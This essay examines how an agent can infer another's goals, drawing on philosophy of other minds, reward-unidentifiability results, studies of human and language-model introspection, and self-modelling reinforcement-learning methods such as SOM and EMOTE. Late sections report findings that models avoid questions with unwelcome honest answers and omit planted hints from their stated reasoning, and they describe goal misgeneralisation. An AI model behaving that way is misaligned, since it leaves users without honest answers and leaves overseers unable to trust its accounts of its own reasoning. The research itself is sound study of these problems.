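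Inferring pain from a groan means reasoning from effect to cause, which the philosopher Alec Hyslop regards as the inference's weak point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that like causes have like effects but denies that like effects must have like causes. The same problem arises when inferring goals, because Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce exactly the same behaviour. An observer who infers a shared planner from shared behaviour therefore cannot rule out the reversed pair. Hyslop would instead start from the body. If my brain states cause my mental states, similar brain states in others should cause similar mental states in them. For planners, this means the probability q should depend on how the other agent is built and how it came to be that way, and much less on whether it acts as the observer does.

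The best-known objection is that the argument generalises from a single case. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, takes the philosopher John Dupré as representative of the critics. Dupré compares the argument to coming across one radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects emit complex sounds. We reject such inferences because we have no reason to think the one case is typical. In Dupré's view, I beg the question if I assume that I am typical, because the dispute is about whether only I am conscious.

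A.J. Ayer replied that the argument rests on far more than one case, since each of us has observed countless connections between our own mental states and our own behaviour. But these observations all come from one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005) points out that they are compatible with other human bodies behaving just like mine but having no mental states.

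The weighting formula shows what Ayer's reply achieves. Suppose that each time the observer examines itself, it measures its own β with an independent error of variance 5. With t² at 4 and s² at 1, one examination gets a weight of 4/10, or 0.4. After a hundred examinations, the error variance of the average is 0.05 and the weight is 0.79. More self-examination can't raise the weight above 0.8, because it makes the observer's estimate of its own β more precise but adds no information about how others differ from it.

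Benham has a better reply, which is that a sample's size doesn't determine whether it is representative. We draw conclusions about gold from an experiment on one lump because we think lumps of gold hardly vary in the relevant respects. The less a population varies, the fewer cases we need. In the terms used above, a small s² gives even a single case a large weight.

This shows that an argument from one case can be good, but not that this one is. We are confident that gold varies little because chemists have examined many lumps of it. Benham accepts that the strength of an analogy depends on relevant similarities, and that his defence leaves the question of relevance open. Human observers do have some evidence that doesn't require looking inside anyone else's mind, since they can see that other people have similar bodies and brains, grow up in similar ways and belong to the same species. This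 makes a small s² more plausible, though it does not show how similar two people's planners are when they pass a cigarette shop.

Many philosophers have tried to avoid relying on one's own case at all by arguing that other minds are the best explanation of what other people do, much as electrons are the best explanation of what physicists observe. Robert Pargetter, who advocates this approach, dismisses some rival hypotheses as implausible, including that God controls other people like puppets and that others have mental states entirely different in nature from his own.

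An inference to the best explanation may well establish that the smoker has a mind, but it does much less to establish what he wants. The reversed pair explains his behaviour exactly as well as the sensible one and is about equally simple, so an observer who calls it implausible is relying on something besides behaviour and a general preference for simplicity. Andrew Melnyk, who defends a mixture of the two approaches, argues that behaviour isn't enough evidence even that other minds exist unless we add what we know from our own case. His claim is more contentious for minds in general than it would be for goals.

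Inferring goals is easier than Mill's task in that the observer can assume the smoker has a mind, but harder in that someone could accept Mill's argument in full and still not know whether the smoker regrets his purchase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the radical doubt that anybody else thinks or feels from the everyday problem of being wrong about what they think or feel, and notes that philosophers used to pay little attention to whether an answer to the first would help with the second.

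Norman Malcolm, a student of Wittgenstein's later work, also rejected the argument's starting point, denying that anyone learns what thoughts and feelings are by looking inward at their own case. If he is right, the formula is wrong to assume that an observer can simply read off its own b.

### Why a sample of one still counts

A statistical reply to the single-case objection came from psychology. Researchers had found that people who make a given choice think it is more common than other people do. They called this the *false consensus effect* because they assumed it was an egocentric error. Dawes first published an argument against this assumption in 1989, and he restates it in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999).

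Suppose two people each draw one chip from a bag containing an unknown mixture of red and blue chips, and one draws blue while the other draws red. Dawes argues that their best estimates of the mixture must differ. If the first draw should not change a person's estimate, neither should the second, because the person is in the same position before each draw. By the same reasoning, even 100,000 draws should not change the estimate. So anyone who learns from large samples has to accept that a sample of one carries some information.

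Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, work through the arithmetic for an urn of 100 chips. There are 101 possible mixtures, from no blue chips to all blue, and each starts with a probability of about 0.99%. After somebody draws one blue chip, the probability that the urn is 80% blue rises to 1.58%, and the probability that it is all red falls to zero. Averaging over all the mixtures, the chance that another draw will be blue rises from 50% to 67%. For large populations, the result after k blue chips in n draws is close to:

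(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A second blue chip raises the estimate to 75% and a third to 80%, so the first chip has the largest effect. When Krueger and Clement gave 97 students a version of this problem, three quarters left their estimate at 50% after the first blue chip. Many people evidently feel that one case proves nothing, but that feeling is a poor guide to how much one case should change an estimate.

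The weighting formula gives the same answer. If every mixture is equally likely, the variance of the true proportion is 1/12, and the average variance of a single draw around that proportion is 1/6. The weight on the draw is therefore (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6), or one third. This moves the estimate one third of the way from 50% to 100%, to about 67%.

Dawes also gives a smaller example with people in place of chips. Three people answer yes or no to two statements, one of which is "I look out for my rights." One person agrees with the first statement and two agree with the second. Each person knows this split but not which statement is the popular one, and has to estimate the proportion who agree with each. Somebody who agrees with a statement should put the probability that it is the popular one at ⅔, so the best estimate of its support is ⅔ · ⅔ + ⅓ · ⅓, or 5/9. For a statement the person rejects,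 the best estimate is 4/9. These estimates have a mean squared error of 2/81, compared with 1/36 for somebody who ignores their own answers and always says one half.

The improvement is modest, about 11%, because the weight on one's own answer is only 1/9, and it is unevenly spread. In Dawes's table, two of the people are in the majority on both statements and the third is in the minority on both. When they project, the two typical people cut their squared error from 1/36 to 1/81, while the third person's error rises from 1/36 to 4/81. Projection is still the best policy for somebody who does not know whether they are typical.

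Dawes reports that colleagues accepted this result only because the group was small. They reasoned that each person makes up a third of the group and so helps to cause the proportion they are estimating. He replies that the correlation between one person's answer and the group's does not depend on its size. If a million people answered in the same proportions, the best estimates would still be 5/9 and 4/9.

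A more serious objection is that I did not draw myself at random. Dawes responds by asking why my answer should tell me more or less about the group than the previous participant's. This is persuasive if we both belong to the group. Vanberg makes that condition explicit in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, where people's traits must come from a common distribution that they do not know. In his model, two states of the world are equally likely, and each person has the trait that matches the true state with some fixed probability. If that probability is 80%, someone with a given trait should think there is a 68% chance that the next person has it too. Vanberg compares this to tasting an unfamiliar food, where my own reaction is a small experiment on how members of my culture or species will react.

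Dawes mentions a case in which the condition failed. When Stephen Hoch asked MBA students to predict the answers to a consumer survey, the students' own answers were negatively related to the consumers' answers. The formula with q in it assumes that one's own case is merely uninformative about outsiders, but Hoch's students would have done better to predict the opposite of their own answers.

Dawes has therefore answered the complaint that one case is too few, but not Dupré's complaint that the one case may not be typical. We know that a chip comes from the bag, but Dawes's arithmetic applies to the observer and the smoker only if they come from the same population, which has to be established separately.

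Chips also differ from planners in that someone who draws one chip can draw more, and the first soon stops mattering. With t² at 4 and s² at 1, an observer who could measure other people's planners directly would reduce the weight on its own from 0.8 to about 0.44 after meeting one other person, and to about 0.1 after meeting nine. (People seem reluctant to do this even when they can see other people's answers. Krueger and Clement's participants gave their own answer more than twice the weight of somebody else's.) Vanberg similarly expects people with minority tastes to stop projecting them once they have seen enough of what others do. But the observer sees only the smoker's behaviour, not his planner, and what it learns from that behaviour about how he plans depends on its initial prior, which came from a sample of one.

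## What an agent must know about its own decision process

The observer in the cake example already knew from inspecting itself that its β was 4. It could not have learned this from its own lunch choices, because those choices, like the guest's, determine only the product of β and preference strength.

The observer must also know which parts of its decision process are its goals and which are not. To find out which reward functions could explain the guest's behaviour, it has to work out p_o(R), the policy its own planner would produce for a reward function R, for goals it does not have. Its own policy gives it the planner's output for only one reward function. To get the others, it has to replace its own goals with someone else's and leave the rest of its decision process unchanged.

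### Behaviour, algorithm and labels

Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* separates three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge covers only the agent's policy, meaning its input-output behaviour. *White-box* knowledge also covers the agent's algorithm, including its modules, what each one calculates and where it sends the result. *Structured white-box* knowledge, Armstrong's own term, adds labels for what the modules mean, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

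Complete access to an agent at one level of description gives complete knowledge of that level, but inferring the next level up takes assumptions. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, for example, since a programmer can always add a pointless calculation without changing the output. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing among these algorithms, because the simpler ones leave out pointless calculations. Simplicity does not help to decide which parts of the algorithm to label as beliefs or preferences.

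In his main diagram, observations flow into two modules, which both pass their results to a third module that picks the action. He labels the first two "beliefs" and "preferences" and the third "action selector". Then he swaps the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", and all the arrows are still correct.

For example, suppose the smoker's algorithm multiplies a number from module A by a number from module B, and he enters the shop if the product is above 0.3. A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.4. He might be 90% sure that the shop has cigarettes and want one only moderately, or he might want one badly and think there is a 40% chance that the shop has any. The product is 0.36 either way, so we can't determine which is true even by reading the whole program.

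We can also redraw the boundaries between modules. In another of Armstrong's diagrams, "beliefs" and "preferences" only pass information along, and the action selector contains the rest of the agent. This agent is almost exactly the indifferent planner, and a preference for simplicity favours it because nobody has to specify where the three modules meet. Armstrong labels one module "Tuna" to make the point that a label can go anywhere if we put no conditions on its use.

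One condition might be that beliefs and preferences both take in observations and feed the action selector. This rules out the silliest labellings but still allows the swap and the pipes. Armstrong therefore wants richer conditions, such as that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. If A drops to zero when the man sees a "closed" sign and B stays where it was, A is presumably the belief. The test is sensible, but smoking is an awkward case because the man's craving may come and go within an hour, while his belief that the shop opens at seven has not changed in years. We could reply that a craving is not a preference, but then we are using our own idea of a preference to correct the test.

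One reader of the post thought the right modules might be easier to find than this, because programs with good reusable parts are shorter. For instance, it is easier to describe what happens when hockey teams switch ends if we have kept each team's preferences separate from the rest of its algorithm. Armstrong answered that separating preferences from everything else is probably not the division that simplifies a program most, though he agreed that this was worth testing. The hockey example suggests that the reader might be right about agents that often change goals while keeping their methods, since, unlike agents with one fixed goal, they have a good reason to store the two separately.

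### Two reasons to fold

*Poker example* describes a case where it is hard to tell what somebody wants, even if we set aside absurd planners. Alice has four tens in the last round of a poker game, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob has raised with great confidence, and Alice can call or fold. She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob and hope that letting him take the hand will put him in a good mood.

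*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* turns Alice into a short program, which starts by estimating her chance of winning:

W = a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₂

Here h₁ is her chance of winning if Bob's cards are random, h₂ is her chance of winning judged from Bob's behaviour, and a sets how much weight each gets. The program calls if W is above 0.5 and otherwise folds. A second version is identical except that it has a "less than" sign in place of the "greater than" sign, so it calls if W is *below* 0.5.

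Alice can see seven of the 52 cards, which leaves 990 possible pairs for Bob, so h₁ is 989/990, or about 0.999. Suppose Bob's confidence lowers h₂ to 0.2.

| The program calls if W is | a | W | Action | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | Call | She wants money and expects to win |
| above 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Fold | She wants money and expects to lose |
| below 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | Fold | She wants Bob to win and thinks that calling would beat him |
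| below 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Call | She wants Bob to win and thinks that calling would let him |

The two programs that fold in this hand would act differently in some others. If Alice had poor cards, with an h₁ of 0.3, and Bob was just as confident, the money-seeker would still fold but the love-seeker would call. Observing more hands would therefore distinguish these two, but it would not distinguish the money-seeker from every possible love-seeker. *Figuring out what Alice wants* points out that there could be an Alice who wants Bob but does exactly what the money-seeker does, at the table and everywhere else. We dismiss this possibility because we assume humans are not like that, not because of anything we have observed in Alice.

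Reading the code gives us information that we couldn't get from watching any number of hands, because programs with identical outputs can differ inside. This is why Armstrong regards access to the algorithm as a way around his impossibility result. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* also lists two other sources of evidence: signs of regret or surprise, and statements that people make when they have little reason to lie. Both are forms of behaviour, and Armstrong accepts that we would probably use our own introspection to decide which signs and statements to trust.

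The natural readings in the table depend on what h₁ and h₂ mean. The meaning of h₁ is fairly clear, since it rises as Alice's cards get better. For h₂, we can see only that it falls when Bob looks confident. If Alice thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer, his confidence means that he has a *bad* hand, and h₂ is really her chance of losing. The program in the second row then folds when she expects to win, so Alice is trying to lose to Bob, even though the code is the same.

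Armstrong suggests looking at how h₂ learns. If that kind of behaviour lowers h₂ further whenever Bob turns out to have had good cards, we have reason to call h₂ an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. This is persuasive, but it assumes that whatever gets corrected by events is a belief, and his next example shows that this rule has exceptions. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to point Alice to "dolphin", and she picks "New York", which is on the coast. Her map of how Bob connects words is wrong, and each round makes it worse. If we judged the map by how it learns, we would say she is trying to lose. Armstrong would still call it a bad model of Bob if it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him.

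An agent that models others must also distinguish their desires from its own. Armstrong proposes looking in the brain for people's models of their situations and for the labels of "better" and "worse" within those models. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* replied that someone who is modelling you has a small copy of you in their head, with its own models and labels, and that these do not show what the modeller wants. An observer that uses itself to simulate a smoker will contain a desire for cigarettes, and it has to know that the desire is not its own.

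### "I know what I want"

Another of Armstrong's readers objected that he knew his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain must encode them. He said it made no sense to claim that nobody could infer them from all the information in his brain, because he was doing so at that moment.

Armstrong answered that goals and rationality together contain more information than behaviour does. People supply the missing information with their theory of mind, which they apply to themselves as well as to others, adding labels such as "happy" or "failed". To extract the reader's preferences from the simulation, somebody would have to define that faculty or locate it in the brain. Locating a pleasure centre would reduce the number of labels needed, but not to zero. The reader came to agree that he had only moved the problem, since someone would still have to specify which part of the algorithm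 "feels like" it has values.

If a man says "I want to quit smoking", something in his brain produced the sentence, and a perfect simulation of his brain would produce it too. But the simulation doesn't determine whether to treat the sentence as a report of what he wants or as one more action, perhaps one that keeps his wife happy.

Armstrong goes further in claiming that preferences are an interpretation of a system, not a fact about it. His theorem with Mindermann does not establish this, because it concerns policies, and the poker programs show that an algorithm can contain more than its policy does. For brains, he has to rely on the weaker argument from relabelling. He concedes in the second Alice post that only a few interpretations of an agent make any sense when its internal structure is rich enough and it deals well with the real world.

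People label their own states without needing a theory of how to do it. If those labels are accurate, a human observer has what they need to form a prior from their own decision process.

### What people can report about their own choices

The best-known evidence against the accuracy of people's explanations of their own choices comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

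These shoppers attributed choices caused by a quirk of their planners to the quality of the goods. A shopper who made the same mistake about somebody else would see a stranger take the right-hand pair and conclude that he cared about fine knitting. Her inference would be wrong even if her planner were exactly like his, because she had misidentified the cause of her own choice.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Many gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers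 called this *choice blindness*. When they later tried a similar trick on 180 supermarket shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

A commenter on *Poker example* had made a similar prediction about Alice, saying that she might not know what she wanted and, if she got Bob, would decide that she had wanted him. But the experiments tested preferences between strangers' faces, which are weak and which people had little reason to remember. They show that people can invent a reason without noticing, but not that a smoker who has said for ten years that he wants to quit is wrong about what he wants.

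In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants made a series of choices about money and similar matters and wrote instructions describing what they wanted. They then had to hand further decisions to one of two AI agents, one that worked from their choices and one that worked from their instructions. The share who picked the agent that matched them better was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. Most chose the agent they believed was better, so they were often wrong about whether their choices or their instructions represented them better.

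### What language models can report

Researchers can run tests on language models that would be impossible on people, because they can change a model's preferences or its internal states and then ask it what changed.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) studied black-box self-knowledge by training models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether their reply to a prompt would be an even number. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training examples did not close the gap.

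The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, a question that matters more for inferring goals. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The models also failed to predict features of their longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by computing its reply internally and then extracting the feature in question. A model that does this has access to its own policy, but not necessarily to any information about why it has that policy.

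In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect changes to their own internal activity. In one case, he recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on ordinary text, and added the difference back in while the model was doing something else. He had told the model that somebody might inject a thought, and he asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported something to do with loudness or shouting before anything it had written could have revealed the concept. The two best models detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best injection strength. Lindsey could verify only this part of their reports, and he warns that they may have made up the rest.

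Newer studies suggest that models often have the relevant information but don't report it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's most likely answer when asked if a concept had been injected was "no", whether or not one had been, although better prompts greatly improved its detection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three smaller models to name the position or answer "none". The models were right between 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They also raised false alarms, and with the digit labels in random order, one model correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the runs without an injection. Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of components, one that affects whether the model reports anything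 and another that helps select the position. When they reset the first group, the model tended to answer "none" even though the second was still supplying the position.

A model's report of a loud thought, or of something odd at position six, doesn't show whether that state is a belief or a want. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came much closer to asking a model for its reward function. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice, such as Macbeth, who is buying a condo. They gave each character random weights, from −100 to 100, for five features, such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on the characters' choices without showing the models these weights. They then estimated each model's feature weights from its new choices, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each feature.

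The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the training on choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. Training on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75 and also improved the models' reports of preferences they had not been trained to have.

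This is impressive, but the researchers named the five features in their question and asked only for a weight on each. Their estimates also treat anything that affects the choices as a preference, so a model that systematically underestimated ceiling heights would appear to give ceilings little weight. And a correlation stays the same if we double every weight, so the test cannot show whether a model can accurately report its own β.

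Evidence is mixed on whether models' statements about themselves match their choices. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation about 12 points higher for tasks they consistently chose than for tasks they passed over, even though they gave the ratings in separate sessions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, higher self-ratings went with *less* of the corresponding behaviour. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) found a much higher correlation between stated preferences and choices when models could decline to state a preference, but the correlation fell to zero or below when they could also decline to choose.

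Like the stocking shoppers, models seem to leave out real influences when they explain their choices. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used hints that researchers had planted in a prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The survey calls the overall evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision processes mixed.

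### Does a training signal supply the labels?

An artificial agent has almost no need for introspection if its reward function and search procedure are separate pieces of code, because its developers know what they rewarded it for. It could load someone else's reward function, run its own search and obtain p_o(R) directly. But the developers' labels can be wrong, because a number they filed under goals may really be a belief, like the chess program's high value for bishops.

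Developers use a reward signal to adjust a neural network during training, but the finished network need not contain that signal. Suppose they reward a delivery robot for reaching a shop that has a green door throughout training. A robot that learned to reach the shop would earn the same rewards as one that learned to reach green doors. If somebody then repaints the door, the second robot goes to the wrong building, even though its goal in the training records is still "reach the shop". Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. If the robot relied on those records to identify its own goal, it would classify its trip to the wrong building as a planning error and expect other agents to make similar errors.

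Human evolution is a real case of the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the idea that many human biases were sensible ways to pursue our goals in our ancestors' environment. They object that this assumes human goals roughly match evolution's, which they say is certainly false. A man who assumed his goal was to reproduce would have to count his use of contraception as a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that language models also acquire wants that nobody rewarded. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between tasks and made them start on the one they picked. Models were more likely to choose the shorter of two versions when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. This tendency grew with capability, although developers often reward models for doing tedious work. The models also avoided questions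 whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the study's scoring, models would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over a comparable one without an unwelcome answer.

Other preferences in the study do fit developers' aims, since models favoured questions where they could be very helpful and avoided ones that risked harm. A training signal is therefore decent, though possibly incomplete, evidence of what an agent wants. Wang and colleagues only suggest that some preferences have no source in training, and this would be hard to prove without the developers' records.

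Even with those records, it would be unclear how to classify the aversion to tedium. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose. Under that definition, a model that prefers the shorter list might dislike sorting words, or it might expect to make more mistakes on the longer one. The dislike would belong in its reward function and the expectation in its planner, and training that rewarded correct lists could have produced either.

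## Algorithms that interpret others through the learner's own network

To apply its own decision process to another agent, a learner must replace its own goal with that agent's and keep everything else the same. This is easy if the goal is a separate input to a neural network, because the designers have already labelled it. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built such a network for *Self Other-Modeling* (SOM), the method they introduced in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

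### Searching for the goal behind another player's moves

In SOM, two players share a small grid, and neither knows the other's goal. Each player's network takes three inputs: the state of the game, the player's own goal, and its current estimate of the other player's goal. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. To interpret the other player, the learner runs a second copy of the network with the same weights, but puts itself in the other player's position on the grid and swaps the two goal inputs. For any goal on a fixed list, the copy gives the probability that the learner would have made the other player's move if it had that goal.

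After each move, the learner adjusts its estimate of the other player's goal to make the observed move more probable, without changing the network's weights. Suppose the other player steps left twice, and the learner's own network would take each step with probability 0.6 when pursuing orange coins, 0.2 for cyan and 0.1 for red. The likelihoods of the two steps together are then 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, so orange is the best guess. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes this as maximum likelihood. In terms of Bayes' rule, every goal has the same prior probability P(R), and P(p) puts all the probability on the learner's own planner.

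Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM on three games. In the coin game, each player has a colour, and both receive the same reward, which is the square of the number of coins they collect together in one player's colour, plus the square of the number in the other's, minus the square of the number in a third colour that neither wants. Three coins in each wanted colour earn 18 points, and two unwanted coins reduce that to 14. SOM players collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the unwanted one. Two other methods learned to predict the partner's next action correctly about half the time, but their players still collected the partner's colour no more often than the unwanted one.

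In the recipe game, two players compete for ingredients, and there are only enough for one of them. SOM won 75–80% of its games against the rival methods, which won 15–20%, but it lost by a large margin to a player that knew its opponent's true goal. In the door game, one player has to stand on a switch so that the other can get through a door. SOM's lead was smaller in this game, where a learner can interpret its partner only if it has learned both jobs itself.

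Across the three games, SOM correctly identified the other player's goal and kept that estimate until the end in about 60–80% of episodes. But its partners and opponents had learned the same games with the same lists of goals. The recipe game came closest to testing SOM on an agent unlike itself, since the opponents had been trained by other methods, but they too had first learned to make the same recipes, succeeding about 90% of the time. Raileanu and colleagues leave modeling players that differ from the learner to future work.

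### Changing places with a cat

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) use a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After every step, their program constructs an imaginary state in which the learner and the other agent have changed places. It then uses the learner's own Q-values for that state to estimate how well things are going for the other agent. Unlike SOM, this method doesn't need a list of possible goals or any of the other agent's behaviour to choose among them.

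A second network, which chooses the actions, learns to predict a weighted average:

κ · [r + γ · maxₐ Q(s′, a)] + (1 − κ) · γ · maxₐ Q(s″, a)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and s″ is the new state with the two agents swapped. The parameter κ sets how selfish the learner is. When κ is 1 the learner is an ordinary DQN, and when κ is 0 it maximizes only its estimate of the other agent's reward.

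In one experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat, and each can harm the other in a collision. The robot earns one point for every step it survives. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn how to survive, because a harmed cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot. In the other experiment, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery is worth 1.0 to whoever takes it, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot with a selfishness of 0.5 produced the most equal division, while one with 0.25 took less than the human.

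The cat and the human both move at random, so neither has a goal for the robot to discover. This does not affect the method, because the robot never uses their actions as evidence. It makes the same estimate for a cat running towards it as for a cat fleeing from it, if both are on the same square. The method is therefore a prior over values that the robot derives from itself and never updates by observing behaviour. It also could not be wrong about the batteries, because the experimenters had set the human to value them exactly as the robot did.

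Bussmann and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall but a cat would not. They suggest that the method could supply a prior for IRL when a learner first meets a new kind of agent. The learner would start by assuming that the agent shares its values, then correct that assumption by observing the agent's behaviour. Their experiments do not test this combination.

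### Imagining a state in which the learner would act alike

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) lets the other agent's behaviour change how the learner projects its values. Senadeera and colleagues followed it in 2024 with a revised version and more experiments. In their example, someone who loves chocolate but dislikes liquorice sees another person enjoying liquorice, and can make sense of that enjoyment by imagining that the other person is eating chocolate.

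In EMOTE, an *Imagination Network* takes the state the other agent is in, sᵢ, and turns it into an imagined state, sₑ. The learner then evaluates the imagined state with a copy of its own Q-function. If the other agent walks left towards a red pellet and the learner cares only about green ones, the network can turn the red pellet green, and the learner would then walk left too. The learner takes its own values in the imagined state as the other agent's values in the real one:

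Q̂(sᵢ, a) = Q(sₑ, a)

Senadeera and colleagues train the Imagination Network to minimise a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − δ) · CE(aᵢ, π(· | sₑ)) + δ · ‖sᵢ − sₑ‖₁

The first part is a cross-entropy, which is small when the learner would probably take the other agent's action, aᵢ, in the imagined state. The probabilities π come from the learner's Q-values through Boltzmann choice with β = 1. The second part adds up the differences between the real state and the imagined one, so that walls and floors stay as they are unless changing them helps explain the action. The researchers balance the two parts by choosing δ between 0 and 1.

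To get from values to rewards, they rearrange the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

R̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γ · maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

If γ is 0.9, the estimated value of stepping left is 13, and the best action in the next state is worth 5, then the inferred reward for stepping left is 13 − 0.9 × 5 = 8.5.

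Senadeera and colleagues tested whether the inferred rewards made a learner more considerate. In two assistive games, the learner could press a button to open a door for the other agent, though it could win without doing so. In two adversarial games, it could earn points by harming the other agent. The table shows how often it opened the door or did harm. The "earlier method" infers rewards by ordinary IRL and then rescales them. The "fixed rule" involves no learning and simply swaps the two agents' pellet colours and hides the button.

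| Learner | Door opened, Assistive 1 | Door opened, Assistive 2 | Harm done, Adversarial 1 | Harm done, Adversarial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | 0.44 ± 0.15 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.15 | 0.29 ± 0.13 |
| Earlier method | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.45 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| EMOTE, feature by feature | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.10 ± 0.08 |
| EMOTE, whole image | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.38 ± 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
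| Fixed rule | 1 ± 0 | 0.19 ± 0.11 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |

EMOTE improved most clearly on the earlier method in Adversarial 1, where its whole-image version did harm in 17% of games, compared with 45% for the earlier method. In Assistive 2, both versions of EMOTE opened the door more than twice as often as the earlier method, although the ranges overlap slightly and the main text does not define them. In another game with two other agents, EMOTE's learners took fewer of the others' pellets than a selfish learner did, but their results were close to those of two of the three standard IRL methods.

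The result in Assistive 2 is odd because the fixed rule, which matches the pellets correctly by design, opened the door only 19% of the time. The button is in front of the door, and the other agent walks towards the door to reach a pellet behind it. In the imagined states, EMOTE sometimes turned the button into one of the learner's own pellets, as if the other agent wanted the button itself, which may have led the learner to press it for the wrong reason. A considerate action is therefore weak evidence that the learner has understood what the other agent wants.

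The imagined states also show that EMOTE learned meaningful correspondences between the two agents' situations. It fairly consistently turned the learner's own pellets into floor, since the other agent ignored them, and turned the other agent's pellets into the learner's. In the adversarial games, the button determines which agent can harm the other, and EMOTE tended to reverse the button's status in the imagined state. Each agent flees when the other is dangerous, so the reversal puts the learner in a situation like the other agent's.

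### Where the unique reward comes from

Senadeera and colleagues claim that EMOTE solves the basic problem of IRL by inferring a unique reward function. They illustrate the problem with an agent that walks from A to B, which could be because B attracts it or because A repels it. They argue that each value function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so once the learner's own values have settled, the inferred rewards settle too.

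The correspondence turns one set of values into one set of rewards, but it doesn't determine which values to start with. Those depend on the imagined state, and many imagined states can explain the same action. When the other agent steps left, the learner could imagine one of its own pellets immediately to its left, a pellet four squares away, or an enemy on its right, because it would step left in each case. These states have very different values for the learner. Its value function includes both attraction to pellets and fear of enemies, so either could explain the walk from A to B.

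The action-matching part of the loss is also biased between these explanations. If there are two possible actions and the learner values the observed action d more than the other, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is about 0.31 when d is 1 and 0.007 when d is 5. This part of the loss is therefore lower for imagined states in which the learner strongly prefers the observed action, even if the other agent barely prefers it.

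Senadeera and colleagues assume that the agents are *analogous*, meaning that for everything one agent values, the other values something to a similar degree. If the learner earns 10 points for one of its pellets, the other agent must value something at about 10. This fixes the scale of the other agent's rewards, which behaviour alone does not determine, but it does not show whether the other agent gives that value to red pellets, buttons or empty corners.

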